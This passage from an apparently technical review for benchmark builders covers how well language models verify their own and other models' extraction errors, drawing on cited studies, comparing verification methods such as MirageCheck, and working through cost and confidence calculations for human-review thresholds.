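For a benchmark builder, this is how much more accurate the automatically accepted records are than the extractor's output as a whole. With *e* as the share of wrong extractions, it equals

(1 − *e*) × (1 − false rejection rate) / coverage − (1 − *e*).

In the opening example, 90.0% of all records are correct. Of the 830 records the verifier accepts, 810 (97.6%) are correct, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. The table compares this verifier with one that accepts everything and with a lenient one whose error rates are roughly those implied for GPT-3.5's pruning call in the medication test.

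| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Verdicts that are right | Accepted records that are correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 20% | 10% | 89.0% | 97.6% | 7.6 points |
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 2.7 points |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |

The lenient verifier has the most accurate verdicts, but it leaves 70 wrong records in the benchmark instead of 20. Verdict accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's usefulness when most extractions are correct. Gain is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't count the correct records that the verifier sends to reviewers.

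Lu and colleagues designed the measure for a different use, in which a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the solver's final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. In tests of 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per question, the gain predicted the real improvement well.

#### Same model, same family, other family

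Lu and colleagues' main comparison used 21 post-trained models, which developers had further trained to follow instructions and reason. Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from other models in its family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems didn't gain more from checking their own answers. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families.

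Lu and colleagues compared the written solutions of 12 models and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This seems to hold even between model families. Post-training made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at verifying other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

Part of the gap between same-model and cross-family gains may come from how Lu and colleagues averaged the results. A verifier's cross-family score covers all the solvers from other families, and most of these are weaker than a strong verifier. Weaker solvers make more errors, many of them on questions the verifier finds easy, while the strong model's own errors are fewer and probably on harder questions. A strong solver also has less room to improve, because one that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points,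 while one that is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40. A fairer comparison would have different verifiers check the same wrong answers.

#### Models that have already checked

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check them while answering. They searched the solvers' output for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Such phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two older families that gained more from self-verification.

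If this is right, the errors left in a reasoning model's answer are mostly ones it has already looked at and missed, and a second call is likely to miss them too. A self-check would then help less when the extractor reasons before filling in the record than when it answers directly. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of a contrast between two pairs of model families that differ in many other ways, and a word like "wait" does not always introduce a real check.

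Verification helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems, and less with questions of factual or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### An audit of own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had different verifiers check the same wrong answers. They studied six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular abnormality. The questions came from five datasets. (A different Jin and colleagues tested invoices at OCBC.)

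Each model first verified its own answers in a new conversation that included the image and the question. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy was 52% to 60%, depending on the dataset, which is not much better than guessing. These verifiers are clearly permissive, but that alone does not show that they favour their own errors.

To find out, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge every one, which gave 122,364 verdicts. They did not tell the verifiers who had written an answer. They then fitted a statistical model that allows for some verifiers being more permissive than others and for some models' errors being easier to accept. What remains is the effect of a verifier judging its own error:

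| Verifier | Odds of accepting a wrong answer if it is the verifier's own, relative to another model's |
|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 |

These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. For its own wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to 3.48, or an acceptance rate of 78%. A ratio of 8.53 raises the rate to 93%. The own-error effect is therefore large, but in this example the verifier would still accept most of these wrong answers if they came from another model.

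#### Style or blind spot?

The effect could still come from models' preference for their own style. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. A preference for style alone should raise acceptance of a model's own correct and wrong answers equally. After adjustment for differences between the models, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was about 10.5 points. The 7.1-point gap between these differences was statistically significant for the six models together, but not for any individual model after correction for multiple tests.

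They conclude that self-preference can't be the whole explanation. It may explain even less than the 10.5 points suggest, because a verifier that answers the question again and compares the results will accept any answer that matches its own, right or wrong. It will therefore favour its own correct answers over other models' correct answers even if style has no effect on it.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues points more directly to a blind spot. When the models retried the questions they had got wrong, without being shown their first answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. The models could not have been agreeing with answers they had not been shown, so most of these errors must come from how they read the image. The researchers say they have not identified the mechanism, and that shared blind spots, answer style and other features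 of the models may all contribute.

Verifiers also seem to keep missing the same errors when their verdicts go back to the model as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, verified and revised. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but approved by the verifier, and at most 5.9% had become correct.

#### Larger models

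The 71% is probably high for verifiers in general. The models were small, and Jin and colleagues found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. *PROVE* (2026) tested larger models on medical images with a more elaborate verification method. Each model did worst when verifying its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.801 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.65 for Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Across all answers, self-verification had an AUROC of 0.726 and cross-model verification 0.821. But GPT-5.4 was the verifier in the cross-model comparison, and it scored 0.801 even on its own answers, so most of the improvement may come from using a better verifier rather than from having one model check another's answers.

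*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models also differ in how strictly they judge whether an AI agent's work meets a list of requirements. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as required. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, even though some of these models had similar overall scores.

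### Errors that models do notice

Models detect some of their own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. The model accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About 24.5% of all its answers were wrong, so roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Allowing it to revise its answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

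Kumaran and colleagues then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They took them from the line break after the answer, before the model had processed the instruction to verify, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a prediction based on the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and whether the answer was correct. The activations also weakly predicted which revisions would succeed (0.614), while the other signals were no better than guessing.

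This suggests that a model evaluates an answer after writing it, through a process partly different from the one that produced it. That is encouraging for self-verification, since a model that could only repeat its first judgement would never catch an error. But the classifier was trained to predict the model's verdict on its own answer. It separated the errors the model would flag from those it would miss, so it is unlikely to help find the missed ones. A benchmark builder also needs an open model to read the activations.

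The published statistics imply that Gemma accepted 68% of its own errors, but only about 31% of plausible wrong answers from elsewhere and under 1% of wrong answers that had nothing to do with the question. This does not prove that it favours its own errors, because they may be more plausible than any wrong answers the researchers could supply.

#### Whose turn the error is in

Part of the problem may be the position of the error in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took the same error and placed it either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. For each of 14 open models without reasoning training, Tsui computed

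blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply / share corrected in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, the relative drop in its correction rate is 1 − 0.28 / 0.80 = 65%. The average drop was 64.5%. Two Claude models had smaller but still large drops, 52.5% for 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Sonnet 4.

"Blind spot" here means that the models tended not to correct errors that were already in their own reply, even though they hadn't made those errors themselves and were able to recognise them. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* followed the extraction prompt with "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which leaves the extraction in the model's own reply. A builder can avoid this by using a separate call that presents the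 record as material to check.

A separate call solves only part of the problem. Tsui also showed models, in the user's message, errors that the same models had made naturally and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Does this carry over to extraction?

Most of this evidence comes from trivia, mathematics and images. An extraction verifier has an advantage because it can look up the value in the document. However, Kumaran and colleagues reproduced their main findings on a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. That task is close to checking whether a paper supports an extracted value, although it involves two sentences rather than a whole paper.

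Style should also matter less, because a number such as 84.1 looks the same whichever model extracted it. If the verifier receives only the source and the value, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, the extractor's style can't bias its judgment. Style could still have an effect when the verifier checks free-text fields or sees the extractor's explanation.

Blind spots are more likely to carry over to extraction. The models that Jin and colleagues tested could also see the source, and they still accepted most of their own errors. Showing them where to look did not reliably help. In 194 cases where the relevant part of the image was known, marking it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points, but it also reduced acceptance of correct answers by 6.4 points. Models may have the same difficulty with a table they have misread.

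Romanov and colleagues repeated their extraction runs and found that 4.4% of values were wrong every time and 19.2% only sometimes. These figures give a rough idea of how often a model that gets a value wrong would get it wrong again. If each unstable value is wrong half the time, a single run gets 4.4 + 9.6 = 14.0% of values wrong, and 4.4 + 4.8 = 9.2% are wrong in both of two runs. About two-thirds of the first run's errors would therefore be wrong again in the second, compared with the 79% that Jin and colleagues found for images. A verifier may do better by judging the existing value instead of extracting it again. But even if it rereads the page from scratch, it would still have a fair chance of noticing the other third.

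#### Direct tests

Very few studies directly test whether models accept their own errors in text extraction. A proper test would have the same verifiers check their own and other models' wrong values against the documents, as Jin and colleagues did with images. None of the extraction studies discussed here did this.

Some studies show that verifiers can be lenient about errors no matter who made them. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table that people had extracted from ten sources, then had a language model review it.

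| Planted error | Wrong entries | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong type of objective | 7 | 0 |
| Entries swapped between columns or rows | 40 | 0 |
| Unrelated text inserted | 4 | 1 |

The model caught 2 of 61 wrong entries in a table made by people, so neither self-preference nor a repeated misreading can explain the result. It cited page numbers for the swapped entries, which appeared in the sources but not under the headings the table gave them. The test is small, and the model reviewed a whole table. Verifiers tend to overlook mistakes in that set-up, so the figure is not typical of checks on single values.

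Other studies show that a second pass can improve an extraction, as it did in the study by Gero and colleagues. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a grading model received the document and the extracted values, scored each field and proposed corrections. The grading model's values agreed with the human labels more often than the extractor's did. Adding a judge to *DTScribe* (2026), a system that extracts descriptions of digital twins (computer models of physical systems), raised its accuracy by only about 2%, while processing time rose from 318 seconds to as much as 905. Neither result shows whether a verifier is more lenient towards its own errors than towards others', because that requires comparing its verdicts on both.

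*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested whether models are lenient towards their own short answers, taken from passages of text. Open models favoured neither their own answers nor those of other models in their family. But the judges replaced exact-match scoring and often did best without seeing the passage. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't favour their own short answers, but it provides little evidence about whether they accept their own misreadings of the source.

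*HALLMARK* (2026) tested three verifiers on a related task, detecting invented references. References invented by GPT-5.1 were the hardest to detect for all three, including GPT-5.1 itself. Two of the verifiers caught 72–73% of them, compared with 87–94% of the fakes that researchers had made by altering real references. Errors written by a model may therefore be hard for every model to spot, not only the one that wrote them. Benchmark builders who test a verifier on planted errors are thus likely to overestimate how well it works.

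A cross-family verifier could improve more on a self-check the more of the extractor's errors it would not make itself. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract data from orthopaedic studies. At least one of the two models was fully correct in over 95% of fields, so both fell short in fewer than 5%. Most of the errors were details missing from complicated fields, such as descriptions of surgery, and a verifier that is given only the extracted values cannot detect such omissions.

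A benchmark builder could run the missing test of whether models accept their own errors more often than another model's. It requires two extractors from different families, about 100 wrong values from each, and a verdict from both models on all 200. If a model accepts 50% of its own wrong values and 30% of the other's, the 20-point difference is about three times its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. The other model's verdicts on the same values show whether one set of errors is harder to detect. Finding the wrong values takes the most work, because people would have to check about 1,000 values from an extractor that is right 90% of the time to find 100 errors.

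## What makes a check by the same model more reliable?

If a model tends to accept its own errors, a benchmark builder can change the information the model gets for the check, add a second model, or train the model to verify. Researchers have tried all three, though rarely on extraction, and some of the obvious remedies helped very little.

### A new conversation

The easiest change is to run the check in a new conversation that includes the record but not the exchange that produced it. This should help a lot, because the models in Tsui's experiments corrected far more errors in a user's message than in their own replies.

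Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the idea on longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and then put five errors, such as a wrong number or a contradiction, into each. In later sessions Claude looked for the 150 errors, and a program compared its findings with the list of inserted errors.

| How Claude reviewed the texts | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
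|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New conversation, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New conversation, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |

A review in a new conversation scored only 1.5 points higher than one in the original conversation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). It scored significantly higher only when compared with a second review in the original conversation.

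Song also originally reported a significant advantage over a single review, but that advantage disappears in the corrected version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). In an audit of one run of same-conversation reviews, 92% of the findings also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded the run because he could not confirm that the findings were the model's own output.

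The small difference may be compatible with Tsui's large one. Tsui let the model continue its own wrong reply without asking it to check anything, whereas Song explicitly asked the reviewer to look for errors, even in the old conversation. A prompt to reconsider may be most of what the model needs. When Tsui added "Wait" after the wrong reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Starting a new conversation takes almost no extra effort, so it is a sensible default for a verifier, but a builder shouldn't expect it to find many more errors than an explicit check in the old one.

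### Checking again

In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), the reviewer asked questions after its first review, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer read the text along with the questions and answers. The second round raised the planted errors found per text from 2.64 to 3.03, but false findings rose from 5.23 to 8.47, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. Song used a different matching program here, so these scores are not comparable with the table above. Two reviews that shared no information had an even lower F1 of 0.263.

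Song's explanation is that a reviewer who must find more errors starts to invent them once the obvious ones run out. A verifier that answers yes or no about one value is probably less prone to this. Repeating a yes-or-no check has a different problem, which Han (2026) analyzes mathematically in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* for pipelines that accept an item only if it passes several checks.

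Suppose 100 records are wrong. The verifier always accepts 20 of them and accepts each of the other 80 one time in ten. On average it accepts 28 of the 100, so its false acceptance rate is 28%.

| Checks a record must pass | Wrong records that pass | Wrong records that would pass if the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.2 |

Most errors that survive one check are ones the verifier cannot detect, so further checks remove very few of them, and at least 20 remain no matter how many checks are run. Each additional check also adds false rejections. If each check rejects a random 10% of the 900 correct records, three checks send 244 of them to reviewers.

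Han's results come from theory and simulation, not from real verifiers, but they suggest a simple measurement. A builder runs the verifier twice on a set of known extraction errors. If it accepts a share *a* of them on a single check and a share *b* both times, the correlation between the two verdicts is

(*b* − *a*²) / (*a* × (1 − *a*)).

In the example, *a* is 0.28 and *b* is 0.208, which gives 0.64. A second check is worth paying for if the value is near zero, but if it is high, the money would be better spent on a different model or a different kind of evidence, as Han also advises. The calculation must use errors the extractor itself made, not planted ones.

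### A second model

Song also had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 texts. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference.

The difference between the models may not be what helped. On the 29 texts for which every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer of these texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a different model from Claude, but its review had an F1 of 24.0%, lower than Claude's review of its own work in the same conversation.

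The two models also found the same errors more often than independent reviewers would. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so about 24 would be shared by chance, but they shared 35. This is an error correlation of about 0.31, within the range other researchers have found between models from different companies. Both models missed the same 65 errors, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

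Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist. An extraction verifier could make the same mistake and reject a correct record because it does not recognize a recent dataset, so it should be instructed to judge names by the document alone.

These figures are uncertain. Song has no raw output for Claude's reviews, only records that another session transcribed, which Song describes as unverified. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it can credit a finding that points to the right line but describes a different problem. It may also have missed correct findings by Claude, because the list of errors was in Korean and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 new-conversation reviews in the first run in English. The 56.7% comes from the first run,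 which was Claude's best. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

When Song repeated the comparison on published results from another benchmark, ReaLMistake, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The reviewers in the main experiment also had no source document to compare the text with, whereas an extraction verifier relies on one.

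### Hiding the answer

A verifier that has seen a plausible value may favor evidence that supports it. A benchmark builder can prevent this by having the model extract the value again without seeing the first result, then comparing the two. The verifier in EviSearch does much the same with clinical trials.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments on medical images, models that answered again in this way usually repeated their error. In a rescoring of 1,503 such cases, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, and 16.0% contained a different or unresolved error. When this method replaced the ordinary check, it accepted about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 71.0% for the ordinary check.

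Comparing a new answer with the old one was more useful as an additional filter. On one of the five datasets, Jin and colleagues kept the ordinary check but also rejected any answer it had accepted if the new answer disagreed. The false acceptance rate fell from 72.5% to 64.9%, while the false rejection rate rose from 14.8% to 18.7%.

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) have the verifier describe what a good result would look like before seeing the actual result, then judge the result against that description. They tested the method on AI agents that browse websites, use desktop software or control a simulated robot, and it increased the share of failures caught by up to 25 percentage points. An extraction verifier could similarly write down how the paper defines a field, and which table and row should contain it, before seeing the extracted value.

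### A test the answer can fail

Jin and colleagues argue that hiding the answer is not enough, because the model still has to solve the whole problem again and stumbles in the same place. Their method, MirageCheck, gives it a smaller question whose answer could prove the original wrong. The method rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which supplies a rival. Three steps follow, each in a new conversation:

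1. **Contrast:** the model sees the two answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish them.
2. **Measure:** the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind:** the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which one it had accepted, and picks the answer that the observation supports. If it picks the rival, the approval lapses.

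The rival never counts as a vote. It only helps to find the right question.

#### An illustration with a table

Jin and colleagues tested MirageCheck only on images, so the following adaptation to text is an invented example. In the table used earlier, Alder has an accuracy of 79.6 and Birch 84.1, but the extractor recorded 84.1 for Alder.

A new call extracts Alder's accuracy without access to the existing record and returns 79.6. The Contrast call receives the recorded value and the new one, but not the table. It returns a note that the two values probably come from different rows and a request for a copy of every row in the accuracy table, with its label. The Measure call receives only the paper and that request, and returns "Alder 79.6, Birch 84.1". The Bind call compares this output with the two candidate records and selects 79.6, and the wrong record loses its approval.

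If the new call also returns 84.1, there is no rival. This would probably be common, given how often models repeat their errors. A builder could then take rivals from the document itself, for example by having code list the other numbers in the same column. The test can still fail if the Measure call copies the table wrongly, perhaps because a heading spans several columns.

#### What it achieved

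The table gives averages over the six models and five datasets. The false rejection rates follow from the other two columns.

| Check | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yes-or-no check | 71.0% | 19% | 55.2% |
| Expectations first (the method of Andrade and colleagues) | 59.4% | 26% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 36% | 59.8% |

Jin and colleagues report that false acceptance fell by 14.6 points, the difference between the last two rows. (Another table in their paper implies 19.4 points, and they do not explain the discrepancy.) Compared with the ordinary check, false acceptance fell by 26 points, but false rejections nearly doubled. If 100 of 1,000 records were wrong, a verifier with these error rates would catch about 26 more errors than the ordinary check, and reviewers would have to read about 150 more correct records. That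 may be worthwhile for an answer key. The verifier is still far from reliable, though the models were small and the task was hard.

Rejecting more answers does not fully explain the improvement, because balanced accuracy fell when Jin and colleagues withdrew the same number of approvals at random on one dataset. More computation does not fully explain it either. MirageCheck needs about nine calls per item, but on two datasets a majority vote among nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. Including the two answers in the Measure call raised false acceptance by 3 points, so leaving them out helps when the question is narrow enough.

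A smaller experiment supports the idea that a verifier needs relevant facts, not just more facts. Five models judged statements about where a marked region lay in an image, for example in the left or right half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the researchers told them the region's horizontal position, and 44% when the researchers instead told them its vertical position, which was true but irrelevant. The row label next to a number may also help an extraction verifier more than several extra pages of the paper.

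### Training the model to verify

All these methods leave the model unchanged. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program compared the final answers with the reference answers. The researchers discarded problems that the model never solved and kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that the model could not do well by approving everything. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model only for correct verdicts.

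The table gives the share of correct verdicts on a test set, and compares this training with the usual kind, which rewards correct solutions.

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on solving problems barely helped the smallest model verify answers, and it made the middle one worse at verifying. Training on verification helped all three models, but it helped the larger two much less, and for the largest it was barely better than training on solving. Models trained to verify also learned to solve problems about as well as with the usual training, and the largest needed only a quarter as much text to do so.

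The solutions in this test came from a different model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so the table measures how well the models verify in general, not whether they became less lenient towards their own errors. Chen and colleagues also plot the smallest model's accuracy on its own solutions, which rose during training. They did not test larger models or tasks outside mathematics.

Tsui trained for a narrower skill, noticing and correcting one's own mistakes. Ordinary instruction-tuning datasets contain almost no examples of this, while datasets written by reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

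A benchmark builder needs an open model and labelled examples to use either approach. Labels are easy to get in mathematics because a program can check the final answer. Extraction labels usually require a person to read the document, and a builder with a few hundred of them might do better to train a small separate verifier, as Barrow and colleagues did for legal documents.

### Sending the verdict back

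Many pipelines return the verifier's verdict to the extractor and ask it to try again. When Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds, most of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the verifier accepted them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The instructions may have contributed to the fall, since they called for a "corrected answer" even when the verdict was favourable.

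With MirageCheck as the verifier, accuracy stayed at about 41.3%. The better check kept the loop from lowering accuracy, but telling the model that it was wrong still did little to improve its answers.

A loop also gives a wrong value several chances to pass. Over the five rounds, the ordinary verifier accepted a wrong answer at least once for 87.7% of the questions that the model had initially got wrong. With MirageCheck the figure was 42.7%, although it rose on three of the five datasets for one of the six models, MedGemma. A pipeline that stops at the first acceptance would put many of these answers into the benchmark without human review. It seems safer to send a rejected record straight to a reviewer, and to let the extractor retry only when a check outside the model finds a problem, such as a quotation that code cannot find in the document or a total that does not add up.

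## Where should the threshold for human review be set?

Even the better checks accept some wrong values and reject some correct ones, so the builder has to decide how low a score must be for a person to review the item. The right threshold depends on how much work a review takes and how much an error would harm the benchmark.

### Weighing a review against an error

Suppose the confidence scores are calibrated and reviewers never make mistakes. Accepting an item with score *s* then costs, on average, the chance that it is wrong times the cost of an error. A review costs the same whatever the reviewer finds. Review therefore pays when

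(1 − *s*) × cost of an error > cost of a review,

which puts the threshold at

1 − cost of a review / cost of an error.

If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A field that scores 0.97 has an expected error cost of 0.6, which is less than the cost of a review, so the pipeline should accept it. A field that scores 0.90 has an expected error cost of 2, so a person should review it.

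Any threshold implies a cost for an error in the answer key, though few builders can say what that cost is. At the $5 per annotation that Wen and colleagues paid, a threshold of 0.95 implies that an error costs $100, and a threshold of 0.99 implies that it costs $500.

The rule fails if the scores are not calibrated. In Goh and Mueller's worked examples, most correct fields have the same score, 0.95, so a pipeline would either accept all of those fields or send them all to reviewers, depending on whether it accepts a score of 0.95.

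The harm an error does also differs between fields. A wrong "win condition" can flip a reference answer, while a misspelt author name may do no harm, so the first should have a higher threshold. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when reviewers have limited time, the order of the queue should depend on how likely an item is to be wrong, whether a review can fix it, how much harm the error would do, and how long the review takes. Once a reviewer has opened a paper to check one field, checking a second takes little extra time.

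#### A test in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied a cost rule to content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. They trained a small classifier to predict whether each verdict was correct, using token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and its reports that a case was unclear. They priced a review by the reviewer's time and an error by the customers the company expected to lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so the simple rule sends a verdict to a person only if it has at least a 64% chance of being wrong.

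For GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on text posts, the reported cost was $127 for trusting every verdict and $38 for using the classifier, which sent 148 verdicts to reviewers. The best single signal, the gap between the two highest token probabilities, sent 331 to reviewers and cost $132.

The classifier's saving over trusting every verdict is much smaller than these figures suggest. The cost formula adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts one for each caught error, so it counts the benefit of each catch twice. The published F1 scores imply that the classifier caught about 105 of the 150 errors in the test. If an error costs 1 and each cost counts once, the classifier costs 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140. That is clearly better than the single signal, which costs about 245, but only about 7% less than trusting every verdict, which costs 150. Results on videos in 12 languages were mixed,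 and some models gained nothing from the classifier.

Bachar and colleagues had the model mark whether a case was unclear because evidence was missing or because the policy was unclear. This distinction could be useful for extraction too. If many fields are sent for human review because the schema defines them badly, rewriting the definitions and extracting the fields again is probably less work than reviewing each one.

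### An example with 10,000 fields

The following numbers are invented. An extractor fills in 10,000 fields and gets 600 wrong. At the middle threshold in the table, the pipeline accepts 8,500 fields, of which 128 are wrong. It sends the other 1,500 to human review, and 472 of those are wrong. Reviewers fix 90% of the errors they see, or about 425. The 47 they miss and the 128 in the accepted fields leave about 175 errors in the benchmark. The last column again gives each review a weight of 1 and each error a weight of 20.

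| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Review queue | Errors left after review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 10,000 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 12,000 |
| Looser | 9,400 | 260 | 600 | 294 | 6,480 |
| Middle | 8,500 | 128 | 1,500 | 175 | 5,000 |
| Stricter | 7,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 105 | 5,100 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 60 | 11,200 |

Moving from the looser threshold to the middle one adds 900 reviews and removes 119 errors, or about one error for every eight reviews. Moving from there to the stricter threshold adds 1,500 reviews and removes only 70 errors, or about one for every 21. If avoiding an error is worth 20 reviews, that last step is not quite worth taking, but it would be if avoiding an error were worth 50.

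Some builders instead tune the threshold to maximise F1, which ignores the consequences of each kind of error. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, did this for a model that turns spoken-style requests to a digital assistant into programs. On 100 requests where the model had low confidence, the tuned threshold cut the number of wrong programs that would run from 67 to 16, but it also rejected about half of the correct ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a wrong program would do.

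### A threshold that comes with a guarantee

A builder may prefer to promise that at most 1% of the accepted items are wrong. To support this, the builder has people label a random calibration sample of items and runs the verifier on the same items. For each candidate threshold, the builder counts the accepted items and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The builder uses the loosest threshold whose bound is at most 1%.

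The bound is necessary because a small sample can look good by luck. If the true error rate among accepted items is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To certify a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, a rate of 1% must produce such a clean sample no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1.

The builder therefore needs 299 accepted items with no errors. If the sample contains one error, the number rises to 473, and with two it rises to 628. These counts include only accepted items, so at 85% coverage the builder has to label about 352 items to get 299.

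A verifier can meet the target and still fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 has no errors only 22% of the time. At the stricter threshold in the invented example, about 0.7% of the accepted fields are wrong, and the builder would need roughly 3,000 labelled accepted fields for an even chance of certifying that the error rate is below 1%. A 5% target needs far fewer labels, because 59 accepted fields without an error are enough.

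Some targets are out of reach without a long queue. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of items that must go to review, even if the scores rank every item perfectly:

minimum review share = (share of wrong extractions − target) / (1 − target).

If 6% of the extractions are wrong and the target is an error rate of 1% among those accepted without review, people must review at least 0.05 / 0.99, or about 5%, of the extractions, even with a perfect verifier. The best extractor in the study by Lin and colleagues was wrong on 47% of the facts, so the minimum for the same target is about 46%. A builder can estimate this minimum from a small labelled sample before testing any verifier.

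#### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Suppose a builder tries 20 thresholds, all with error rates slightly above 1%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would pass and the builder would adopt it. The tests use the same calibration set, so their results are correlated and the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

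The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test must hold at 0.25%, which requires 597 accepted items without an error instead of 299.

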